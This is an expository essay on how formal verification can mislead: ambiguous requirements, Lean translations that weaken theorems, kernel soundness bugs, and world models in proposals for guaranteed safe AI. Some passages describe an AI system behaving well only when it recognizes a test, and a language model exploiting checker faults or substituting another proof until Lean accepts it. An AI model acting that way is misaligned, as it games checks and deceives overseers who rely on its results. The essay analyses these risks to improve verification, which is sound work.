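The three false certificates all come from a task about gift cards. A customer who loads $100 or more receives a $5 bonus. The balance may never exceed $500, and the program must report an error for a load "that would take it over". Suppose someone loads $495.01 onto an empty card. Read literally, the rules say:

1. The load itself does not exceed $500, so the program must accept it.
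2. The load is more than $100, so the customer receives the bonus.
3. The balance is now $500.01, which violates the limit.

Both formalizing agents and all three language models that wrote code counted the bonus toward the limit and rejected the load. This interpretation removes the contradiction, and many store owners would probably prefer it. But the request doesn't say that the bonus counts toward the limit, and Shashank intended the literal reading, under which all three programs reject a valid load.

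The protocol had flagged the phrase about the limit as ambiguous and did not certify that requirement. It did not flag the requirement on accepting loads, although the meaning of that requirement depends on the same question. Both readings of it agreed and the code satisfied both, so the protocol certified it for all three programs. Solvers later proved the result for every input, which strengthened the evidence that the code conformed, but the proof still relied on the interpretation that both readings shared.

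A task about saving files contains a similar error with more serious consequences. The request is to call a function that forces a file onto the disk. Python may still be holding part of the text in its own buffer, so a program that doesn't write out the buffer first could lose that text in a power failure. Neither agent's reading required this step, and a program that skipped it met every requirement in both readings and passed all three language models' tests.

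Long before language models, software engineers tried a similar defense called N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from the same specification so that a disagreement between the versions can reveal an error. Shashank cites a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which found that independently written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

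Separating the agents cannot solve this problem if the text itself causes the errors. Suppose 10 of 100 requirements contain an ambiguous phrase, and two agents working separately each have an 80 percent chance of misreading each phrase but make no other mistakes. Each agent then misreads 8 percent of all requirements. If those errors were spread at random across all 100, both agents would be wrong on about 0.6 percent (0.08²). But the errors all fall on the same ten requirements, so both are wrong on 6.4 percent (0.10 × 0.80²), ten times as many. The three translators in Amazon's service could make the same wrong choice for this reason.

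In the hardware study, disagreement between the two agents was a more reliable sign of error than agreement was of correctness. All 45 disagreements involved real errors, while the agents were right in 9 of the 11 cases where they agreed. Both wrong cases involved an ambiguous sentence about the arbiter. All the agents were Claude models. Language models from other companies might make different mistakes, but they would still have to interpret the same ambiguous sentence.

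### A third reading and its cost

After seeing the gift-card failure, Shashank added a step. For each flagged phrase, another agent writes a reading that nobody had chosen. If that reading changes the meaning of any requirement, the protocol withholds the certificate and asks the author. On the gift-card task, it withheld certification for exactly the two requirements that depended on the bonus.

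The protocol originally issued 90 certificates across the ten tasks, 87 true and 3 false. The new step removed all 3 false certificates, but also 12 true ones. The extra agents cost $25. Shashank then wrote a narrower rule that withheld only 3 true certificates. Both rules came after the failure they were supposed to prevent, and the narrower one also came after the results of the first, so success on the same ten tasks is weak evidence that either would work elsewhere. The narrower rule has yet to be tested on new tasks.

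The step also depends on someone noticing the ambiguity. For 8 requirements across the tasks, both original readings accepted behavior that the intended reading rejects. An alternative reading could reject that behavior for only 5 of the 8.

Each certificate the protocol withholds creates more work for the author. In an automated run on the gift-card task, the protocol certified 7 requirements and generated 24 questions. Shashank did not measure how long people take to answer them or how often they answer wrongly. The questions are about the request, so the answers remain useful when a language model rewrites the code.

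For short requests, telling a language model to ask questions may work better than the protocol. Shashank used 20 programming problems and 60 altered versions that were ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. The language model alone asked about 56 of the 60 altered versions and 1 of the 20 originals. The protocol finished reviewing 53 of the altered versions and asked a solver-backed question on 34. It also did so on 3 of the 19 originals it could review. The protocol's questions did often include a specific function call that the request's author could judge.

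## Mathematical proofs checked in Lean after machine translation

In mathematics, the requirement is the theorem, which people have often stated long before a language model works on it. It should therefore leave less room for misunderstanding than a request for a checkout function. But the theorem must be translated into Lean's language before Lean can check it, and language models now write many of these translations along with the proofs.

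### What the kernel certifies

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel checks that this object, a proof term containing every step, has the right type. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026) determined what passing this check establishes for statements of second-order arithmetic, which are about natural numbers and sets of them. Lean can prove such a statement exactly when it follows from ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, plus the assumption that infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, a kind of very large infinite set, exist.

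To know what Lean has confirmed, a reader must read the final statement, every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, and any axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. The reader does not need to read the proof term.

### A Goldbach theorem proved with 3 and 3

Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number from 6 upward is the sum of two odd primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a Lean statement that looks like this claim but is much weaker. In simplified form:

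```
∀ n ≥ 6, Even n → ∃ p q,
  Prime p ∧ Prime q ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧
  (p + q) - n = 0
```

For integers, (p + q) − n = 0 means the same as p + q = n. But natural numbers can't be negative, so when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0. The last line of the statement therefore requires only that p + q ≤ n.

The proof uses p = 3 and q = 3 for every even number from 6 upward. For n = 20, subtracting 20 from 6 gives 0 in Lean's natural-number arithmetic, so the condition holds although 3 + 3 is not 20. The proof passed six kernel checks, and it uses standard arithmetic, the standard definition of a prime and no added axioms. Karazoupis then tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers with ordinary integer arithmetic, and the sum was correct only for 6.

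The kernels made no mistake, because the statement is true. Karazoupis planted the fault, so the experiment doesn't show how often language models make such errors.

Other errors prevent a proof. The Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it can't be proved because it is false: Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A translation error that makes a theorem false is therefore likely to attract attention, while one that only weakens it can go unnoticed, like a missing precondition in planning.

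### What Lean confirmed about Navier–Stokes

In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning they predict an infinite speed at some point. It published a paper with the argument and a Lean version of the proof. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, do not dispute the theorem, and they make no claim that the paper's argument is wrong. They dispute that the Lean code confirms that argument. A language model can be asked to do either of two jobs:

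- **Proving a given statement.** Someone has already translated the theorem faithfully. The language model receives a written proof and has to produce a Lean proof of the theorem. It succeeds when Lean accepts the result without gaps or added axioms.
- **Translating a whole text.** The language model has to translate every definition, lemma and proof so that each keeps its meaning. A different statement doesn't count, even if it is true and Lean accepts its proof.

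Lean can tell whether a language model has succeeded at the first job but not at the second. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small theorem about the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

which is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof. It states that p has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so that

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 the right side is −1 while p(0) is 1. The second claim is wrong too, because x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra found the correct roots and used

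p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1).

A square is never negative, and x + 1 is nonnegative for x ≥ −1, so this proof works and Lean accepts it. This shows that the theorem is true, but it does not check the written proof.

The usual procedure favors replacing the written proof with another one. The language model revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, but Lean does not check whether the reasoning matches the original. If the written proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different proof.

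### Four derivatives in the paper, five in Lean

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between OpenAI's paper and its code. One of them concerns a lemma about the equation Nφ = F on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. N measures how fast a function changes in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the solution φ in terms of F. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that G and its derivatives up to order r reach. Then the two versions are

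Paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K are constants that may depend on m. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper needs control over four more derivatives of F, and the Lean code needs five.

The difference comes from the proofs. Both break F into waves, each with a frequency k, and add up their contributions:

1. In the paper, a bound on m + 4 derivatives of F makes the wave at frequency k shrink at least as fast as |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾.
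2. Solving the equation costs one power of |k|, and taking m derivatives of the solution costs m more. What remains is |k|⁻³.
3. In two dimensions, the sum of |k|⁻ᵖ over all frequencies other than zero is finite when p is greater than 2, so an exponent of 3 is enough.
4. The Lean proof uses a more general auxiliary theorem, which works with an exponent of 4 and therefore requires one more derivative of F.

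The paper's count is correct, so the mismatch doesn't indicate an error in the lemma. But Lean has confirmed only a weaker lemma, so a mathematician who cites the paper's version can't rely on the code for it. Elsewhere, the paper and the code use different arguments to bound the effect of pressure and arrive at different expressions, neither of which follows easily from the other.

None of this weakens the theorem, because the Lean proof depends only on its own lemmas. But OpenAI describes the contents of its code repository as formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper, and readers could easily take that to include the paper's lemmas. The findings of Bastounis and colleagues support their conclusion that the paper needs the same peer review as any other.

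The written argument matters because mathematicians want to understand and reuse it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims verified in Lean, but that believing them is basically an appeal to authority until one has studied the argument. Readable arguments may also arrive later than they used to, because researchers now use Lean code as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up properly, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

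### Why no program can translate every text

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit on faithful translation. They imagine a textbook that defines a number without showing that it exists. The author chooses a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

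The remark is trivial if r exists. But if the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always solve the equation, so no n of the required kind exists and r is undefined. A natural-looking Lean translation still passes. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so Lean sets n = 0 and r = 1 and confirms that the two sides are equal. Like subtraction that stops at zero, this convention supplies a value where the original mathematics has none.

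A faithful translator would have to recognize that this text can't be translated as it stands. With nine or more unknowns x₁, …, xₖ, no program can decide for every polynomial whether the number n exists, even if it can look up whether any given computer program ever stops (the halting problem). More complicated definitions lead to problems at every finite level of the standard ranking of undecidable problems. Bastounis and colleagues summarize this by calling faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem".

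The result applies to a program that must respond to every text with either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none is possible. It does not apply to a program that may also give no verdict or ask the author. The difficult texts are also unusual. Authors normally prove that a number exists before they use it. A translation can require that proof, and Lean would then reject the example with x₁ + x₂ − n. Bastounis and colleagues describe current methods as "doomed to mistranslate", but their theorem implies only that any such method fails on some texts and gives no error rate.

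It also doesn't explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code. Anyone who reads the two statements side by side can see the difference between four and five derivatives. GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in just over three minutes when Bastounis and colleagues asked it about this lemma and the pressure bound.

In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean and produced about 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. For one of the books, Meta reported that it had formalized 56 percent of the target statements, but one of these users, Jack McCarthy, could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked faithfulness mainly with other AI systems. The quotations come from a discussion thread, not a systematic audit, but they suggest that current methods can fail on ordinary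 textbooks for reasons unrelated to undecidability.

### Four questions about 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a language model. About 45 percent came with Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the others because of a sign error. The Xena Project post, published in November, sets out four questions to ask before anyone concludes from such code that a paper's theorem is correct. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, which applies them to a website's own Lean files, condenses them roughly as follows:

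1. Does the Lean statement match the written one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code (13 percent), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

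The papers accompanying OpenAI's December 2026 disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture also claim more than Lean checked. The conjecture implies that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's usual smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, which the Lean proof does not cover.

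A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare statements easily, but some statements rest on a great deal of code. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which human experts check carefully. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions.

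The author considers the proof by far the best evidence that Axiom's definitions are right. That is reasonable for some errors. If a faulty definition dropped a group from the list, the theorem would be false, and Lean should reject any proof of it. But if a definition were loose enough to add groups to the list, the theorem would be weaker but still true, and Lean could accept a proof of it.

Very long Lean code can be hard to compile. Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean and asked the post's author to look at it. The author ran it in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files, and soon ran out of memory. Compiling it took a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Under the Lean community's guidelines, the build must also include the file containing the main theorem, since Lean doesn't check files that the build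 leaves out.

Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. Most mathematics needs at most three standard ones. An extra axiom could stand for a known result that is too hard to formalize, or it could assume what needs to be proved. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) did not rule out extra axioms but warned that each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". The comparator tool can restrict proofs to a list of axioms supplied by the user, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory.

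The list of axioms a theorem depends on can change while the theorem's meaning stays the same, so a changed list isn't always a warning sign. In one of Artificial Wasteland's examples, an unchanged theorem depends on two axioms under one Lean release and on all three standard axioms under the next, because Lean finds a different proof of a small intermediate fact.

Artificial Wasteland applied all four questions to the 26 files behind its claims of machine-checked theorems. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest Lean release, and eight theorems in the others used an axiom that the website had not listed. The most common fault, which no kernel could have found, was overstatement, with thirteen statements on the website claiming more than the files proved. The sample is small and comes from a single site.

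Nobody has yet worked through the four questions for many of OpenAI's manuscripts. The post's author has no reason to expect failures but wants people to do the tests. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalization effort but are deeply concerned about calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They think a poorly executed effort would more likely than not do lasting damage. A misstated definition in a shared library could do such damage, because later theorems inherit it.

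### A false disproof that two kernels accepted

The question about a second kernel became urgent after July 25, 2026, when Ramana Kumar published Lean code, written with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem. Lean's kernel accepted the code, but the proof exploited a fault in the kernel, as de Moura explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

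The fault involved nested inductive types, which are types built from smaller copies of themselves inside other types. When processing such a type, the kernel could drop some of its parameters before checking them. An invalid expression in one of those parameters could lead to a proof of False, from which every statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of False on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. Normal use of Lean would not have triggered the fault, because the software in front of the kernel checks these parameters. The code had to bypass that software and send the faulty definition directly to the kernel.

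An independent kernel called nanoda also accepted the supposed disproof. It checked the place that the official kernel missed, but the version used was a week old and had a different fault, which its developers had already corrected. The proof relied on the faults in both kernels. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the language model had seen the report about nanoda.

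Rushby ranks an unsound prover far below wrong formalization as a source of error, and that ranking probably still holds for proofs that people write in good faith. A language model that tries thousands of approaches until a checker accepts one is more likely to find a fault in the checker, and it may not distinguish an exploit from a proof. The term for verifier errors in the bound on false acceptance is then no longer negligible unless the checkers also improve.

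Lean's proof checkers have improved. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a project with several kernels. One of them, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent, so some trust is still needed. A translation of con-leche into another programming language guards against faults in Lean's compiler. None of these kernels would reject the pair (3, 3), because they all check the same statement.

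### The Connes rigidity conjecture

In one dispute, both sides had Lean code that compiled. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced a disproof of one of Alain Connes's conjectures, along with nine other results. The model that found the arguments also formalized each of them in Lean.

The conjecture concerns groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Every group has a group von Neumann algebra, an algebra of operators that retains some information about the group. Connes conjectured that this algebra determines the group completely when the group meets two conditions. The first is that the group is ICC, meaning every element other than the identity has infinitely many conjugates. The second is that it has Kazhdan's property (T), a strong form of rigidity. A counterexample would be two different groups that have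 the same algebra, with at least one of the groups meeting both conditions.

theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, later quoted an objection to OpenAI's disproof from the abstract of a paper on PhilArchive, a philosophy repository. According to the abstract, the disproof is invalid because its construction fails in two independent ways, which can be traced through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code. The objector reported formalizing both obstructions in Lean without errors or gaps and concluded that the conjecture remained open.

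Both sides' code can compile, but if the obstructions refute OpenAI's theorem, the two results contradict each other. In that case, unless the kernel is at fault, at least one side's formal statements don't mean what their author says they mean, and running the kernel again would not show which side's.

The best evidence about the conjecture itself comes from a separate proof. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) presents a different counterexample, constructed with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou used Lean only for selected parts, then revised and checked the argument and published it in readable form.

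Zhou's paper also explains why OpenAI's construction works. Each of its groups combines a commutative group D with another group H that acts on D. The von Neumann algebra depends on how H acts on a probability space derived from D. Different choices of D can give equivalent actions and therefore the same algebra. In one of OpenAI's groups, every element of D other than the identity has order two, so applying it twice gives the identity. In another, D contains elements of order four. H contributes no elements of finite order apart from the identity, so only the second group has an element of order four, and the groups therefore differ.

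Zhou describes OpenAI's groups as meeting both of Connes's conditions, and Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, records the conjecture as disproved by OpenAI. Zhou's paper does not address the objection or examine OpenAI's Lean definitions. But its counterexample refutes the conjecture without relying on those definitions, so the objector is wrong to conclude that the conjecture remains open.

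### Why true statements imply each other

If a trusted Lean version of a theorem exists, a program can compare a machine-written version with it. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SemantEq* why the obvious test, proving that each statement implies the other, accepts too much. For example, Mathlib contains proofs of both "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational". To show that the first implies the second, a prover can ignore the first and prove the second, and the same method works in the other direction. Any two theorems are equivalent in this sense, so more unrelated pairs pass the test as provers improve.

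The round-trip test on the Texas statutes largely avoided this problem, because a rule about stopping at red lights is true in some situations and false in others. Mathematical theorems don't vary by situation, so the test can't tell them apart that way. Goldbach's conjecture easily implies Karazoupis's weaker statement, but proving the converse would require proving the conjecture for even numbers from 6 onward. Once a prover can do that, the test will count the misleading version as equivalent to the real one.

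SemantEq instead requires a chain of permitted steps from each statement to the other. There are four kinds:

- rearranging the logic, for example by changing the order of two conditions
- replacing an expression by one that a theorem in the library declares equal or equivalent
- adding a variable or filling one in
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping one of two claims

None of these steps proves a statement from scratch. Weakening can turn a theorem into a special case, but the two statements pass only if another chain of steps leads back to the theorem. A program checks the steps in the proof term rather than the proof script, because a script can mention the other statement without using it.

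Li and colleagues tested 1,303 pairs of statements from a public benchmark. A search program based on SemantEq accepted 242 of the 369 equivalent pairs and none of the other 934. BEq+, an earlier method that restricts the prover instead, accepted 228 equivalent pairs and 10 non-equivalent pairs. On another 100 non-equivalent pairs, assembled to test the new checks, BEq+ accepted 54 and SemantEq accepted none.

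A language model also wrote proofs. When prompted only for proofs that compile, it proved both directions for about two in five of the non-equivalent pairs. A second program then checked every proof for forbidden steps. It accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs and, with the best prompt, 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 266 for the search program. A stronger prover can raise the number of equivalent pairs accepted without loosening the criterion.

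The program rejects a statement whenever it finds no acceptable chain, so some rejected statements are faithful. SemantEq compares a candidate with the formal reference, not the original text, so a candidate that repeats a mistake in the reference will pass. For famous open problems, the Formal Conjectures project collects Lean statements that could serve as references. For a lemma in a new paper, such as the one with four derivatives, someone must first write a reference and check it against the text.

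## World models in proposals for guaranteed safe AI

A proof that a self-driving car will not hurt anyone needs a mathematical description of roads, weather and people, whereas a Lean proof depends only on definitions and axioms. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems build such descriptions and use them to prove that their systems are safe. Its 17 co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, think tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a system's safety, because testers can miss failures and a deceptive AI system might recognize a test and behave well only during it.

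### Three components and their levels

The proposal has three parts:

- The **world model** describes mathematically what would happen in the world after each possible output of the AI system.
- The **safety specification** defines which of those outcomes are acceptable.
- The **verifier** proves that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

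The world model and the specification together make up the formal model. Under the proposal, the world model must also be faithful, since it has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

A specification can allow a small risk. One example, from Dalrymple's plan for a British research programme, amounts to

P(the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 1/10,000.

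Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to obtain each part by how much safety each way would provide if it worked, with six levels for world models.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have made |
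| 3 | Causal models, possibly written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The lowest of the eight levels for specifications is having no specification. Level 3 is a handwritten rule for a limited property, level 5 is a specification that AI assembles from parts people have audited, and level 7 would capture everything people want in every context. The eleven levels for verifiers run from no guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only the top three verifier levels strong enough, including a proven bound on the probability of failure.

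### AI as author, people as auditors

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and other systems with well-understood surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI systems that deal directly with the economy, ecosystems or human users. One alternative they suggest is to have language models write probabilistic programs, which calculate with uncertain quantities. This would scale well, and people could read the result. They expect accurate prediction to be the main difficulty.

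They place such a world model at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly someone audits it. They say level 3 requires a full audit by experts in the field, but do not estimate how many errors such an audit would miss. The same program from the same language model could therefore be rated level 2 or level 3, depending only on the human review.

Two of the automatic aids they suggest have weaknesses seen in the earlier cases. For world models learned from data, they would favor theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error. This check can miss an omitted fact, as it did when the police officer was left out of the traffic rule. To train translators of mathematics, they would treat a formal statement as a correct translation if a prover can prove it and it helps to prove other statements, as the original does. The weakened Goldbach statement would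 meet the first condition, so only the second could rule it out.

### A self-driving car on a wet road

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car as one application. Its specification is a "rulebook" of ranked rules. The world model has to describe the rest of the car, the people and objects around it and how they behave, the layout of the road, the time of day, the weather, and what humans want. Experts would write some of these components, and others would be learned from data. A backup system would have a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions.

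In a simplified version with invented numbers, the car must never hit a pedestrian. If it travels at speed v, takes time t to react and then brakes with deceleration a, it stops after

d = vt + v²/(2a).

The car drives at 14 meters per second, about 50 km/h, and reacts in half a second. The world model has it decelerate at 7 m/s² and assumes that no pedestrian steps out less than 25 meters ahead. The car travels 7 meters before it brakes and 14 meters while braking, 21 meters in total, so the verifier proves that it always stops in time.

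Suppose a language model wrote the world model and included rain's effect on the cameras but left out its effect on the road. On a wet road the car decelerates at only 4 m/s² and needs 31.5 meters to stop, so it reaches a pedestrian 25 meters ahead while still moving at about 26 km/h. The proof remains valid because the world model uses the dry-road deceleration in every scenario, including the rainy ones. The certificate still lists rain among the conditions it covers.

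Facts about people can also change after the audit. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a self-driving car's test record may become misleading if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. This kind of change would also undermine a proof. If pedestrians learn that these cars always stop and start stepping out 18 meters ahead, the car will hit them even on a dry road.

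### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, set out to put the idea into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original plan, describes a "gatekeeper" that allows an AI system to operate only after a simple program has checked a proof of its safety. The proofs would rest on the world models, so teams of people would have to audit the models.

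ARIA planned for AI to help with most of the modeling. It would train AI systems to collect physical data from spreadsheets and technical drawings, extract equations from scientific papers, propose models from data alone, and discuss parts of a world model with experts. People would review every change before it entered the shared record. ARIA planned to demonstrate the approach on a task such as balancing an electricity grid. The programme had a budget of £59 million.

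ARIA began with the mathematics, and it lists 22 theory projects meant to define common languages for world models, specifications and proofs. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams started work on applications. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The team is now developing tools with industrial partners, though ARIA does not report a safety certificate for any of these tools.

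In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million strand that would have trained specialized AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA instead put more effort into the modeling and proof tools, which it intends to release as open source.

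ARIA then dropped the planned second round of physical applications in favor of cybersecurity. The programme was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million. ARIA asks for proofs under clearly stated assumptions about what an attacker can do in its current call for further projects. A separate team will try to break each verified system.

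Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, has taken over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and aims to make society more resilient instead. The plan is still for people and AI to write world models together. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The programme is due to end in 2027. The change of course postpones the hardest test of world models, but ARIA made it because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not because world models had failed.

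### Too much world to model

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) compares the proposal with what engineers can prove today. The computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars had a formally verified design, but nobody proved anything about the landing or the chance of a defective transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to software.

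Biology is much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that would verify whether the risk from a given DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating trillions of cells for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single simplified cell for 20 minutes of its life. Nobody could measure a body's starting state in enough detail either. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likens the task to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

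Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be vague as long as it is not wrong. For example, it may state that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. Let R be the set of all courses of events that can happen when the AI system operates, and W the set that the world model allows. If R ⊆ W and the verifier proves every course of events in W safe, then every course of events in R is safe too. The extra possibilities in W concern the AI system's surroundings, so allowing too many of them only makes the proof harder, whereas in planning it was dangerous for a domain model to allow the robot too much.

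For the virus, Ammann proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which requires modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. The proposal is a good reply to Dickson's point about computation and starting conditions, but it may not cover every route to harm. For example, a DNA sequence could encode a toxin that works without entering a cell the way a virus does.

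In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, also a co-author of the 2024 paper, proposes a way to avoid modeling the biology. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesis machine refuses all others. The machine is far easier to model than the biology, and the proposal answers Dickson's objection for the machine. The board would still have to judge whether the listed sequences are harmless.

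### What caution costs

In the car example, a more conservative world model lowers the speed that can be proved safe. If the model allows any braking deceleration from 4 to 8 m/s², the verifier will approve a speed of at most 44 km/h. If ice can reduce the deceleration to 1 m/s², the limit falls to 24 km/h. If pedestrians may step out at any distance, no speed above zero is provably safe.

Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, dismissed as "risible" the claim that conservative models can be both sound and useful. The dismissal seems too sweeping for braking distances, which engineers can measure and bound, but more convincing for human behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to make a model of people both readable and highly accurate, and they would let the model allow a range of behaviors instead. One commenter asked how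 anyone could construct such a range for human psychology or write a specification that keeps an AI system from exploiting it.

A range also protects only against uncertainty that the author has noticed. A language model that omits the effect of rain on braking will not give the deceleration a range. A commenter on Dickson's essay gives a software example, in which a program sends ordinary requests that happen to trigger an undiscovered fault in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Proving that the program harms no other system would require a formal model of every server it might reach, including the faults nobody has found.

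Omohundro addresses this problem by verifying the systems that might be attacked. Their owners know how they are built and can prove that no attacker of a specified kind will succeed. ARIA's cybersecurity projects also work this way. But this protects only the verified systems, so a dangerous AI system could still do harm elsewhere.

Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies. The first is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who would rely on tests instead, though the assumptions could still be false. The second is that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, an accurate world model must be possible. But this doesn't show that the kind of world model they need is possible. An attacker has to predict one course of events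 well enough to succeed, while a guarantee requires a model that covers every possible course of events and that people can audit.

### Probabilities inside and outside the world model

Dickson also accuses proponents of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that the approach relies on a quantified risk instead. That answers the accusation as far as the 2024 paper is concerned. But the verifier calculates the risk inside the world model, and the risk that the world model is wrong comes on top:

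P(harm) ≤ p + δ,

where p is the certified bound and δ is the probability that events depart from what the world model allows. If p is 0.01 percent and δ is 1 percent, the total is 1.01 percent, and a better proof would hardly change it.

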